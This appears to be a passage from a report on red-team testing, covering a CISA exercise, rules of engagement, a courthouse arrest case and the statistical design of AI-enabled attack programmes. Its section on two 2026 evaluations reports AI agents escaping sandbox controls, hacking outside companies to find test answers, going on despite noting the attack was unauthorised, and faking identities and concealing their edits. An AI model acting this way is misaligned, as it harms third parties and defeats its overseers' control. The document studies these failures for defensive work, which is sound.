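CISA's testers then searched the organisation's internet addresses and found a web server running an old service with a known flaw. The server already contained a web shell, a small program that lets whoever finds it run commands remotely. It was probably left over from a programme in which the organisation had invited outsiders to look for weaknesses. The testers used the web shell to get in.

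After that, the red team needed only simple methods. The account they controlled had more rights than necessary, and the server was connected to a shared disk holding the personal folders of hundreds of users. On the disk they found a password in plain text and 61 private keys, which are files that let their holder log in to other machines. Within a week they had moved to several Linux servers. About two weeks after the break-in they took over a domain controller, the machine that decides who can log in to the organisation's Windows computers, and could then reach nearly any of those computers.

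The defenders' successes are harder to interpret. CISA thought the open web server was so dangerous that it officially warned the organisation about it during the test. The defenders started hunting for intruders after that warning, so their later successes don't show that they would have noticed the break-in without it. They took the website off the internet but left the server running, and declared an incident a week later. Over several weeks they drove the red team out of all but four machines. They noticed, for example, that somebody was using a powerful key at unusual times.

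Most of this happened on Linux systems. On Windows, the defenders missed the forged login credentials that the red team used to move around. They relied on security software installed on individual computers, which the red team got past partly by making its files too big for the software to upload for inspection. Some older machines had no such software, and the red team stayed on them undetected for months.

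By then the testers had reached some of the organisation's most sensitive systems. They and the trusted agents agreed that the defenders should stop blocking them and only report what they saw. In Europe this would have come close to a limited purple team exercise and would have needed the regulator's approval. What the testers achieved after that shows how far an unopposed intruder could go, but not whether the defenders could have stopped one. Even then, the testers found no route to the network that runs the physical equipment. They did get into a monitoring screen for it, but they had little time left and didn't pursue it.

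CISA then staged 13 deliberately noticeable events to see who would react. An attempt to send out a gigabyte of fake sensitive data failed, probably because a filter blocked it, but the testers got the same data out in smaller pieces. They also created accounts with the highest administrator rights. The organisation had an alert for this, but someone had switched it off. After the trusted agents had it switched back on, the testers repeated the step and the alert worked. Of nine users hit by a simulated ransomware attack, two reported it, five probably restarted their computers, and one kept closing the ransom message and went on working.

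The account of these reactions comes partly from the organisation itself, because CISA's testers couldn't see everything the defenders did and had no white team to observe for them. A European control team, which includes someone who can see the blue team's detections, would have produced a better record.

After the attack, CISA learned that the organisation's security staff had already warned managers about the outdated software, and the managers had accepted the risk. A participant in the outsiders' programme then broke in through the flaw, which won the managers' support, and the staff put a filter in front of the website. But they set the filter only to monitor traffic, so it recorded attacks without blocking them.

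### What one test can show

A successful break-in proves that one route exists, but it doesn't show how many others there are. CISA's test proved that an outsider could reach the organisation's domain controller, but the team got in by only one route. If the organisation had only deleted the web shell, the flaw beside it would still have been open. A European test usually tries about three scenarios on a bank with thousands of computers and employees.

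When a red team fails, the evidence is much weaker. Suppose 90 out of 100 banks have a route that a particular red team could use, and the team would find it in 80 percent of tests. It breaks into 72 banks and fails at 28. Of those 28, 18 have a route that the testers missed, so a bank with a clean result still has a 64 percent chance of being vulnerable to the same team. CISA's emails, for example, failed because of one control that the testers hadn't discovered, and another attacker might have found a way round it. The testers' failure to reach the physical equipment is also weak evidence of safety, because they were short of time and had to work under rules.

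Results also go out of date. A commentator in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* called CBEST tests "limited point in time assessments" and recommended using them to supplement firms' own continuous testing. Three years is a long time between tests, particularly if AI speeds up attackers as much as NATO's Ellermann-Kingombe warned.

Experienced professionals carry out European tests, as they did the tiger teams' break-ins, so neither can show whether a beginner with a good AI model could do the same.

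Practitioners largely accept these limits but say the test was never meant to certify security. The ECB describes it as a learning experience, and defenders would learn less from a list of technical flaws.

The test also exposes failures of process. For these, it matters much less that the test covers few routes, since one unread alert is enough to prove that staff can miss alerts. In the 13 tests covered by the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic*, the testers found passwords in spreadsheets and open shared folders, badly adjusted alarms, and helpdesks that did little or nothing to check the identity of people who contacted them. A firm can start checking who is calling its helpdesk without knowing every route into its network. The testers used 469 tactics successfully, about 36 per firm, but this counts steps rather than break-ins, so it can't be used to rank the firms' defences.

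The practitioners' argument is convincing as long as the organisation acts on what it learns. The organisation in CISA's case had already heard about its outdated software from its own staff and from an outsider who broke in through it, but the flaw was still there when the red team arrived.

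## Rules that prevent lasting damage

A red team testing a live organisation does things that would be crimes without permission. It copies passwords, reads other people's files and plants malicious software on machines that customers depend on. The rules of engagement, which both sides sign before the test, give the testers permission and limit the harm they can do. Some danger remains even with good rules. The European Commission warns that testing live systems can crash them, or cause the data they hold to be lost, altered or disclosed.

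### What the document contains

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* dates from 2008, but its template for rules of engagement is still a good starting point. The credit union could fill in the template before its red team test.

The head of the test team and a senior manager have to sign the document. Like most employers, the credit union forbids anyone to break into its computers, so the document must authorise the testers to do so. The director can only give permission for what the credit union controls. If another company hosts the website, NIST advises getting that company's written consent too.

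The document then lists the systems that the testers may attack, by name and network address, and the systems they must leave alone. The second list might include a payroll database or an old machine that crashes when scanned. NIST also tells testers to check that the listed addresses belong to the organisation, because one wrong digit could lead them to attack someone else's network.

Limits on timing and pace keep the test from disrupting normal work. NIST suggests testing in the evening, but a covert red team can't work only at night if it needs a loan officer to open an attachment. A better rule for covert tests is to avoid particular dates. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) gives the example of quarterly financial statements. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so a red team that guesses too fast can lock out the whole staff. Praetorian's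 *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing* sets a limit of one guess per account per hour.

The testers' notes amount to instructions for breaking into the credit union, and they may also hold members' data. If a criminal steals the notes, the test has caused a real breach. NIST wants testers to encrypt sensitive data, and the ECB wants them to explain how they secure their own servers and to delete the client's data after delivering their reports.

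The document also needs a list of people to call, with substitutes, and clear grounds for stopping, such as the test breaking something or a real attacker turning up. To help the control team tell a real attacker from the red team, the red team gives it the web domains, email addresses and digital fingerprints of files it will use, as far as it knows them, before the test starts. If the blue team reports an intruder whose tools don't match these details, the control team should assume that the intruder is a real attacker. In that case, NIST recommends that the testers leave the affected systems alone until the defenders have dealt with the incident and somebody with authority lets the test resume.

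Under the ECB's TIBER-EU framework, the control team can halt a test at any time if it fears damage to a system. It may also have to restrain the defenders, known as the blue team, and the European Commission requires it to consider what they might break. An analyst who shuts down the payments server to expel an intruder could do more harm than the red team, which would not actually move any money.

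Throughout the test, the red team records each action with its time, tool, command and source address. Most importantly, this log lists the changes the testers have to undo. It also lets both teams replay the attack later, and it can clear the testers if somebody blames them for an unrelated crash.

The Commission's clean-up rules require testers to shut down their remote-control channels, remove their backdoors and other malware, and securely delete any passwords they obtained. They must also tell the bank which accounts they compromised. Backups made during the test need checking too, because restoring one months later could reinstall the red team's malware. As a further precaution, a kill switch stops a tool from running outside the agreed systems or after a set date.

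The ECB prefers to leave restoration until after the replay and the purple team exercise, which can be ten weeks after the attack ends. Cleaning up earlier would destroy material the teams want to study, but waiting leaves tools in place that somebody else might find. The web shell that let CISA's testers into their target was probably left over from an earlier test. The red team could reduce the risk by cutting its remote-control channels on the last day of the attack and leaving only inactive files for the replay.

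### Acts that the rules forbid

The Commission's regulation forbids five things in a threat-led test:

- unauthorised destruction of the firm's or its suppliers' equipment
- uncontrolled changes to information or computer systems
- deliberately interrupting a critical or important function
- attacking systems outside the scope without authorisation
- disclosing the results without authorisation

The ECB's framework has nearly the same list for its contracts and adds blackmail, and threatening or bribing employees.

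The ban on changes covers only "uncontrolled" ones, so a red team may alter a payment record if the control team has agreed which record and how to restore it. An accidental outage doesn't break the rule against deliberate interruption, but the client still suffers it. For such cases, the Commission requires outside testers to carry insurance that covers negligence and misconduct.

NIST has no such fixed list and instead tells each organisation to state the prohibited activities unambiguously, such as creating or modifying files. This works well for local hazards, such as a fragile machine that only the IT staff know about, but a careless organisation could forget to prohibit something serious. The European list sets a minimum that a bank can't waive, and the test plan can add local prohibitions. Programmes outside finance would do well to combine a fixed minimum with local prohibitions in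 the same way.

Criminals do bribe and threaten people, so these bans leave a real attack route untested. The credit union won't learn whether a cashier would sell a password for $5,000. It could discuss that case in a tabletop exercise, but it shouldn't make the offer, because that would tempt a real person. Testers may deceive staff within limits. The ECB requires the test plan to set ethical boundaries for social engineering and to explain how the testers will protect people's privacy. NIST adds that the results should not single out individuals, so the report shouldn't name the loan officer who opened the attachment.

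### Showing destruction without causing it

Some of the attacks that organisations fear most, such as ransomware that encrypts every file, are destructive by design. Under NIST's approach, the red team stops before any action that would cause damage and must then show that it could have taken that action.

The simplest proof is a marker file, a small, harmless text file that the testers put in the folder holding the credit union's loan records. It shows that they could have changed or encrypted what was there. To prove that they could steal data, they can copy out an invented member record that the control team planted. They can use a dummy transfer to prove that they could make payments. CISA's testers similarly sent out fake sensitive data and showed users a simulated ransom message.

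A marker file left in place of ransomware can make an attack look more likely to succeed than it is. Writing one file creates almost no activity, while ransomware that rewrites 40,000 files in an hour might set off alarms and give the defenders time to stop it. The marker can also make the consequences look milder, because nobody finds out whether the backups take two days or two weeks to restore, and managers never have to decide whether to pay the ransom.

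Testers can go further on a copy of the system. They can encrypt everything on it, see when the monitoring software reacts, and time the recovery. NIST recommends a copy for any technique likely to knock out a service, and for tests that could expose sensitive personal data. But it warns that a copy usually differs from the original in ways that hide weaknesses. The copy may have newer software, or lack the forgotten account that would have let the red team in.

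The credit union can get most of the evidence by placing a marker file on the live system and running the encryption on a copy. The marker file shows that an intruder could reach the loan records, and the encryption run shows what would probably happen next. The credit union should also practise restoring from its backups. The ECB expects a bank to confirm before the test that it can back up and restore its systems, but a bank that has never done a full restoration may wrongly believe that it can.

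### The courthouse in Iowa

Even careful testers can get into trouble if the wrong person gives them permission. In 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired the security firm Coalfire to test its computers and buildings. Two Coalfire testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, had written authorisation, according to the Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *County Pays $600,000 To Pentesters It Arrested For Assessing Courthouse Security*. The rules allowed them to pick locks as long as they did no significant damage. The physical tests covered five locations, according to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026).

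One night in September they entered the Dallas County Courthouse. They set off the alarm on purpose to see how quickly the police would respond, and waited for them to arrive, according to *A Message of Support*, which Kennedy, the head of another testing firm, wrote while the two men still faced charges. Six law enforcement officials told them they were free to go, their lawyer recounts in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026). But the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, had them arrested. The building belonged to the county, and in his view the state's court officials had no right to let anyone break into it.

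The two men spent about 20 hours in jail. Security Today's *Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared* (2020) reports that the original charges were third-degree burglary and possession of burglary tools. Prosecutors reduced them to trespass and then dropped the case in early 2020. The testers sued the county and the sheriff for wrongful arrest and defamation and settled for $600,000 on 21 January 2026.

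The settlement is an agreement to pay and end the case, so it leaves open whether a state body can authorise a break-in at a county building. Other testers can't rely on it as a precedent. DeMercurio and Wynn say it confirms that their work was authorised, and it does suggest that the county didn't want to defend the arrest in court.

Six officials accepted the testers' paperwork, but the seventh, whose county had never agreed to the test, did not. NIST's rule about networks owned by others would have covered the problem if someone had applied it to the building. NIST also recommends a signed form with contact details for testers to show to police, but the form doesn't authorise a test if the signatory has no power to permit it. The court officials could have asked the county to sign and told one senior person in the sheriff's office. If that person had kept the test secret from the officers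 on patrol, it would still have measured their response time.

### What changes when the attacker is an AI agent

Most rules of engagement rely on a few experienced people knowing what their client would object to. AI agents make this less reliable in three ways.

A European red team reports to the control team at least once a week, which is reasonable when the testers work office hours and think before each risky step. An AI agent is fast and doesn't need to sleep, so it could work for up to 168 hours between reports.

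Many agents can also run at once, so a limit that is safe for one agent may be unsafe for the group. Suppose the credit union tells each of 50 agents to try at most one password per account per hour. Even if they all obey, each account could receive 50 guesses in the first hour and lock almost immediately. The limit works only if shared software counts all the agents' guesses together.

The third difference is how human testers and agents interpret the goal. A human tester told to recover a hidden string "by any means" understands that this doesn't include harassing a stranger. An agent may treat anything that could lead to the string as part of the job, and two incidents in July 2026 showed how far agents can take this.

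### Two evaluations that reached outsiders

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. It had relaxed the safeguards that apply to its public products and intended the agents to work without internet access. The agents got around those controls, exchanged notes on an improvised message board, and looked for answers to the test on other companies' computers. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

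The main victim was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They also broke into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform, and took over a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the right answer through cheating. But some had read the test's public code and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the answer, so they kept attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, and the days of hacking did not raise their scores.

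Some of the agents had noticed the boundary. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", then went back to pursuing the goal. Another paused over the same concern, and a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI had several chances to step in sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how much this mattered. They repaired the affected system and the evaluations resumed. An alarm on 19 July led to a wider investigation, and the next day OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face.

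By then Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it had reported the attack to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens, the strings that let software log in to their accounts. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI locked away the research model and delayed some training. It is isolating its test environments more strictly, restricting internet access and using more computing power to monitor what models write as they reason.

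The second incident happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this was not an escape, and it had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

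In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Other actions included sending harmful files to strangers and leaving accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases only vigilance prevented it.

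This went on from 25 July until 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They later worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users the agents had contacted.

AISI found faults in its own exercise. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it didn't monitor the runs as they happened. In some runs a mistake in the instructions led agents to conclude that they couldn't solve the task within its intended limits, though agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. AISI is now adding finer controls on internet access, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

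AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under unusual conditions, and that it can't yet tell when the agents understood that their targets were real. These caveats are a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from an ordinary chatbot. They are much less reassuring for anyone planning a red team exercise, who would probably want the same conditions: a strong model, relaxed filters and a hard target. OpenAI has also reported other cases in which its models reached the public internet during outside evaluators' tests.

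### Extra rules for AI attackers

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the lessons of the Hugging Face break-in as mostly old ones, such as isolating any machine that runs untrusted code, and the attacker's speed and autonomy as new. That seems right, but the same speed and autonomy make the old rules insufficient when they are written down but not enforced. A programme that uses AI attackers needs several additions to those rules.

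The agents should have no connection to outside networks unless someone has justified it, which is now AISI's policy. Organisers can load the tools beforehand and provide a saved copy of public documentation. This makes the exercise less realistic, because a criminal's agent can look up the latest news about a software flaw. A test of a live organisation can't be fully isolated, since the attack has to come from outside. The credit union could pass all the agents' traffic through a gateway that reaches only the addresses in scope, and have a person approve every message before it goes to staff.

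The agents' instructions should state the scope, and technical limits should enforce it. Instructions are easy to add, and AISI regretted leaving some out. But OpenAI's agents wrote that their attack was probably unauthorised, and the group went ahead anyway. A login that works only on the listed machines and expires on Friday limits an agent however it interprets its instructions. OpenAI's technical barriers also failed, so neither kind of limit is enough alone.

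An agent should also be able to report that it is stuck on any task and have that count as a legitimate result. In a live test, the control team could then decide whether to offer a leg-up. OpenAI blames the incident partly on agents that hardly ever gave up, even when a task looked impossible.

Someone with the power to stop the agents has to watch them work. Nobody can read 122 runs as they happen, so software has to pick out suspicious actions, hold them, and pass them to a person for a decision. The number of agents running at once should depend on how many held actions the people on duty can judge properly. If alerts pile up unread, the organisers are in the same position as the organisation in CISA's test.

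Limits on time and money also help, because the agents that drove the OpenAI incident used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning. But a low limit would hide what a well-funded attacker could achieve. A sensible compromise is to pause the run at the limit, have a person review the agent's actions, and extend the run if they find no problems.

The organisers should rehearse the stop procedure before the first real run. They can start some harmless agents, give the stop order, and check that every process has ended and every login has stopped working. Stopping the agents doesn't remove fake accounts or recall files they have sent to strangers, so the log has to record everything they create. The organisers should also clean up after each run. At AISI, later agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

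Before the test, the organisers should also tell the companies whose networks the agents will cross, and give them a phone number that someone answers day and night. If an agent reaches an outsider's systems, the organisers should tell the outsider immediately, even before they understand what happened. Hugging Face spent days investigating an attacker that OpenAI could have identified if it had watched its own evaluation more closely.

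The credit union can then widen the agents' permissions in stages. At first they work on a copy of its systems. Next they may inspect the live systems but not change them, and later they may make changes that a person approves one by one. Ten clean runs are weak evidence that the agents are ready for the next stage. About 8 percent of AISI's runs went wrong. If the credit union's agents failed at the same rate, and each run was independent, there would still be a 43 percent chance of ten clean runs. The gateway, the live watch and the stop procedure should therefore stay in place at every stage.

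## Designing a programme for AI-enabled attack and defence

A programme to study AI-enabled attacks should start from a specific decision, because different decisions need different experiments. For example, the credit union might have only enough money either to pay an analyst to watch for alerts at night or to pay staff to install security patches within a day instead of a month. The director should hire the analyst if AI attackers usually reach the payments database at night, when nobody is reading the alerts, and pay for faster patching if they usually get in through flaws that the software's maker has already fixed.

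A company about to release an AI model has to decide how strictly to block requests for help with hacking. It needs to know how much the model would help a beginner, which a test of the credit union's alerts wouldn't measure. A ministry deciding whether to warn every hospital in the country needs results from many networks, since one hospital's weaknesses may be unusual.

The organisers should also write down which results would change the decision. If the director is going to hire the analyst whatever the red team finds, she should skip the exercise and put the money towards the analyst's salary.

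### Choosing the attacks

No programme can test every attack. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) narrowed the choice for Google DeepMind by asking where AI would save attackers the most money. They started with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyber attacks and picked seven types of attack that were common, did serious harm and could benefit from AI. These include phishing and the zero-day attack, which uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

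They then split each attack into the seven stages of the "cyberattack chain", a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. In the credit union's red team test, finding the loan officer was reconnaissance, preparing the malicious attachment was weaponisation, emailing it was delivery, and gaining access when she opened it was exploitation. A criminal would then leave a way back in (installation), control the hacked computer remotely (command and control) and target the payments database (actions on objectives).

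Ten security experts at Google estimated how much work a typical expert there would need, without AI, to repeat each stage of thirteen famous attacks, such as the WannaCry ransomware of 2017. Rodriguez and colleagues call a stage a bottleneck if it takes at least 10 percent of an attack's total work. Weaponisation was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and took 36 percent of the work on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and averaged 19 percent, while installation averaged 3 percent.

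Each stage's share of the total cost limits how much AI can save there. Eliminating the cost of installation would make the average attack 3 percent cheaper, while cutting the cost of weaponisation by nine-tenths would make it 32 percent cheaper. By this reasoning, a red team with time for only one stage should test whether AI can build the malicious tools.

The estimates are rough, though, and come from one or two experts per attack. Google also picked the thirteen attacks for their exceptional impact, whereas a gang attacking a credit union may rent its malware and spend very little on weaponisation. Experts' estimates also don't show what stops a beginner, who may be unable to do something that takes an expert an hour. A programme that studies beginners should observe where they get stuck.

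Records of actual misuse are a useful check on these estimates. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 actions by these users to techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. Two-thirds of the accounts had used Claude to write malware. Only 54 had used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine in a network to others, as the red team did when it crossed from the loan officer's computer to the file server.

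Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the user seemed to be, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Technical skill and the number of techniques used, security analysts' traditional measures of an attacker, were poor guides to risk. Their correlations with the rest of the score were 0.28 and 0.27, so each accounts for less than 8 percent of the variation. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

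The group behind a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 scored the full 100 with only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, but this group stood out for its scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and other agents to work with. The scaffold let Claude carry out one stage of the attack after another with little human help.

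Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4 points on a score of how worrying their activity was, against 46.8 for all accounts. That finding is partly circular, because the score gives extra weight to such techniques. The sample also includes only users whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, and the score doesn't measure whether their attacks worked. The result about skill and breadth is more useful for a red team. Giving a simulated attacker a longer list of techniques won't make it much more dangerous, but a better scaffold might. The red team could therefore test the same model twice, once as a chatbot that advises a person and once as an agent that runs the tools itself.

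Late in 2026, criminals began to run part of the attack process without a person. In September, Google had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Two months later, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first case, a system Google calls exploit_agent. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), its agents compare the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, which helps them work out what the maker fixed. They then write an exploit and launch it against sites that may not have installed the patch.

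Google's analysts found the system on a server that its operator had left exposed, next to data stolen from victims. A note in the configuration file called the system a "pilot". Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a break-in that AI ran from end to end, but his quotes from Google cover only finding and exploiting flaws. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google hasn't said how many victims there were or shown that the stolen data came from one of the system's own exploits.

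The credit union can test this threat by having its red team give an agent a newly released patch and measure how long the agent takes to produce an exploit that works on a copy of the credit union's website. If the agent needs a day and the IT staff need a month to install the patch, the website is exposed to attack for about 29 days. The team has to run each exploit to check that it works. After the makers of the PHP programming language patched two flaws in October, hundreds of exploits that didn't work appeared online.

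Criminals often use open-source attack frameworks such as ARTEX and PentAGI, so a red team can run the same ones. For now these tools are fast and noisy, which makes them easier to detect. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months and expects them to become stealthier, so a year-long programme should include an agent instructed to avoid detection.

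### Who attacks and who defends

The attacker in an exercise can be a novice, a novice with AI, an expert, an expert with AI, or an AI agent on its own. The network can have no defence, automated tools that nobody is watching, a human team, or a human team with AI. That makes twenty combinations, and few programmes have the resources to run them all. The table gives the purpose of each one worth running.

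| Attacker | No defence | Automated tools | Human team | Human team with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | What beginners can do today | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| Novice with AI | How much AI helps beginners | Run only if they succeed without a defence | Drop | Drop |
| Expert | Time and cost without AI | Drop | How well defenders do today | Whether AI helps them against today's attackers |
| Expert with AI | Time and cost with AI | Drop | Whether defenders can cope when only the attacker has AI | What happens when both sides have AI |
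| AI alone | Whether it can finish at all | Whether ordinary tools stop it | Whether people react fast enough | Whether AI makes them fast enough |

The company releasing a model mostly needs the "no defence" column. The gap between novices with and without AI measures how much the model helps, and the expert's result shows how far the novices still fall short. The credit union can leave out the novices and concentrate on testing its own defenders against an expert with AI and against an AI agent working alone.

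Testing whether AI favours attackers or defenders requires all four combinations of expert attackers with and without AI against a human team with and without AI. Suppose the attackers succeed in 40 percent of attempts when neither side has AI, 65 percent when only they have it, 25 percent when only the defenders have it, and 45 percent when both do. A study that gave AI only to the attackers would find that their success rate rose by 25 points, and one that gave it only to the defenders would find that it fell by 15. Neither would show that the attackers gain five points when both sides have AI.

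The organisers can drop seven combinations. Novices who can't break into an undefended network without AI won't break into a defended one. If they often break into the undefended network, the task is too easy to measure what AI adds, and the organisers should replace it. Experts don't need to be tested against automated tools without human defenders, because professional red teams already get past such tools regularly, as CISA's did. Novices with AI need to be tested against human defenders only if they beat the automated tools.

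Everyone should attack the same network with the same goal and time limit. Organisers can restore a network between attempts, but the people defending it will remember the last attack, so each human defending team should face each attack only once. Half the teams could face attack A without AI and attack B with it, while the other half face A with AI and B without it, so that neither the order nor the difficulty of the attacks favours one condition.

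### Choosing the setting

The same combination can give different results on a hacking puzzle and on a company's real network. More realistic settings generally carry more risk and allow fewer repetitions.

| Setting | Realism | Repeatability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle with a hidden string to find | Low: usually one weakness and no defenders | Very high | Low, if isolated |
| Cyber range | Medium: several machines, but invented users and data | High, once somebody has built it | Low, if isolated |
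| Copy of a real network | High for the machines, low for the staff | Medium: slow to build and restore | Medium: the copy reveals real weaknesses and may hold real data |
| Live network | Highest | Low: staff learn and systems change | High |

Ranges differ greatly. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) counts ten ranges, and some of their exercises involve little more than guessing a password and gaining higher rights on one machine. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) uses several ranges, some of which resemble a company's internal network. The agents tested there exploited real flaws in websites and moved through internal networks, but their results varied widely between runs, and they left warning signs on defended networks. Tests on undefended ranges alone would have missed those signs.

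A programme can begin with cheap settings and carry only what matters into more expensive ones. Puzzles can show whether a model can do a bottleneck stage at all. A model that can't write a working exploit for a known flaw in a puzzle probably won't do it on a range, but one that solves every puzzle may still fail to navigate a range of thirty machines. Ranges suit most of the comparisons in the grid. To choose between a night analyst and faster patching, the credit union needs tests on a copy of its own network, followed by a few live attacks under the rules of engagement to see how its staff react.

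### How many runs are enough

Suppose one model breaks into a simulated network in three runs out of ten, as a model did in a test by AISI, and a second model does so in two. This is very weak evidence that the first model is better. The exact 95 percent interval, which is the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well, is 7 to 65 percent for three successes in ten and 3 to 56 percent for two. At the ends of the first interval, a model with a true success rate of 6.7 percent would succeed three or more times in only 2.5 percent of such tests, and a model with a true rate of 65.2 percent would succeed three times or fewer equally rarely.

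Organisers can work out beforehand how many runs they need. They usually accept a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and want an 80 percent chance of detecting one that does. If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂, and p̄ is their average, each attacker needs roughly this many runs:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a 20 percent success rate from 50 percent takes 39 runs per attacker, and distinguishing 20 percent from 30 percent takes 294 (the formula gives 38.5 and 293.2, rounded up). The approximation slightly underestimates the runs needed when samples are small, and a standard correction raises the two figures to 45 and 313.

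An AI agent can make 294 attempts on a range while the organisers do other work. If five human defenders needed a day for each attempt, 294 attempts would take 1,470 person-days for one condition. Exercises with human teams can therefore detect only large differences in success rates. Recording times as well gives more information from each attempt. For example, if the blue team expels the intruder every time, the attacker's success rate is zero with or without AI, but AI may still have cut the time the team needs from nine hours to two.

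Ten failures in a row are weak evidence that an attacker is harmless, just as ten clean runs were weak evidence that the credit union's agents were safe. If an attacker's success rate is p, the chance that it fails in all ten independent runs is (1 − p)¹⁰. That chance is 5 percent when p is 26 percent, so ten failures can't rule out, with 95 percent confidence, an attacker that succeeds a quarter of the time. Ruling out a success rate of 5 percent with the same confidence takes 59 failures in a row.

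### One network a hundred times

More runs on the same range make the result more precise, but only for that range. Suppose an agent breaks into half of all company networks 90 percent of the time and into the other half 10 percent of the time, so its average success rate is 50 percent. The organisers build a network of the easy kind, run the agent 100 times and see 90 successes. Their exact 95 percent confidence interval is 82 to 95 percent, which is right for that network but far above the average for all companies. A thousand more runs on that network would only narrow the interval around 90 percent.

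They would learn much more by spreading the 100 runs across networks. In this example the variance between networks is 0.16, and the variance between runs on the same network is 0.09. For k networks with m runs on each, the variance of the estimated average is 0.16/k + 0.09/(km). Its square root, the standard error, is the typical size of the error in the estimate. The standard error is about 40 percentage points for 100 runs on one network, 9 points for five runs on each of 20 networks, and 5 points for a single run on each of 100. Extra runs on the same networks reduce only the second term, 0.09/(km).

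NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the tasks in the test, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on the wider set of tasks they represent. Evaluators often report one percentage without saying which of the two they mean. AISI calculated the margins of error in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* by repeatedly resampling both tasks and runs, so they reflect the choice of tasks as well as chance. It left cyber ranges out of its estimates of how fast models were improving because it had only two at the time.

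Most evaluators have few ranges because building them takes a lot of skilled work. AI agents can help by reading documentation, writing the configuration and checking that the parts fit together, although *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that experts still have to design the scenarios. The networks should also differ in the ways that real organisations do, such as size, age, suppliers and quality of monitoring. Twenty networks built from the same template may all have the same weak spot, in which case the organisers would learn little more from them than from one.

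The number of networks the programme needs depends, again, on the decision. The credit union is concerned only with its own network, so repeated runs on a good copy of it are the right choice. The ministry that may warn every hospital needs many networks, even if that means only a few runs on each.

### Fixing the measures, the budgets and the secrets

Before the first run, the organisers should settle the main measure, the number of runs and the result that would change the decision. The credit union could measure the share of night attacks in which an AI agent reaches the payments database before anyone acts on an alert, and agree to hire the analyst if that share exceeds 25 percent. Otherwise they may be tempted to try several measures and report the most striking result. If AI made no difference, a team that tested ten independent measures at the usual 5 percent significance level would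 still have a 40 percent chance of finding at least one statistically significant effect.

Ambiguous runs also need scoring rules, and the team should set them before it sees the results, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose the rules that suit it. The rules should cover cases such as a range that crashes halfway through a run, an agent that steals the administrator's password but never finds the database, and an agent that finds the answer in a file the organisers left behind by accident.

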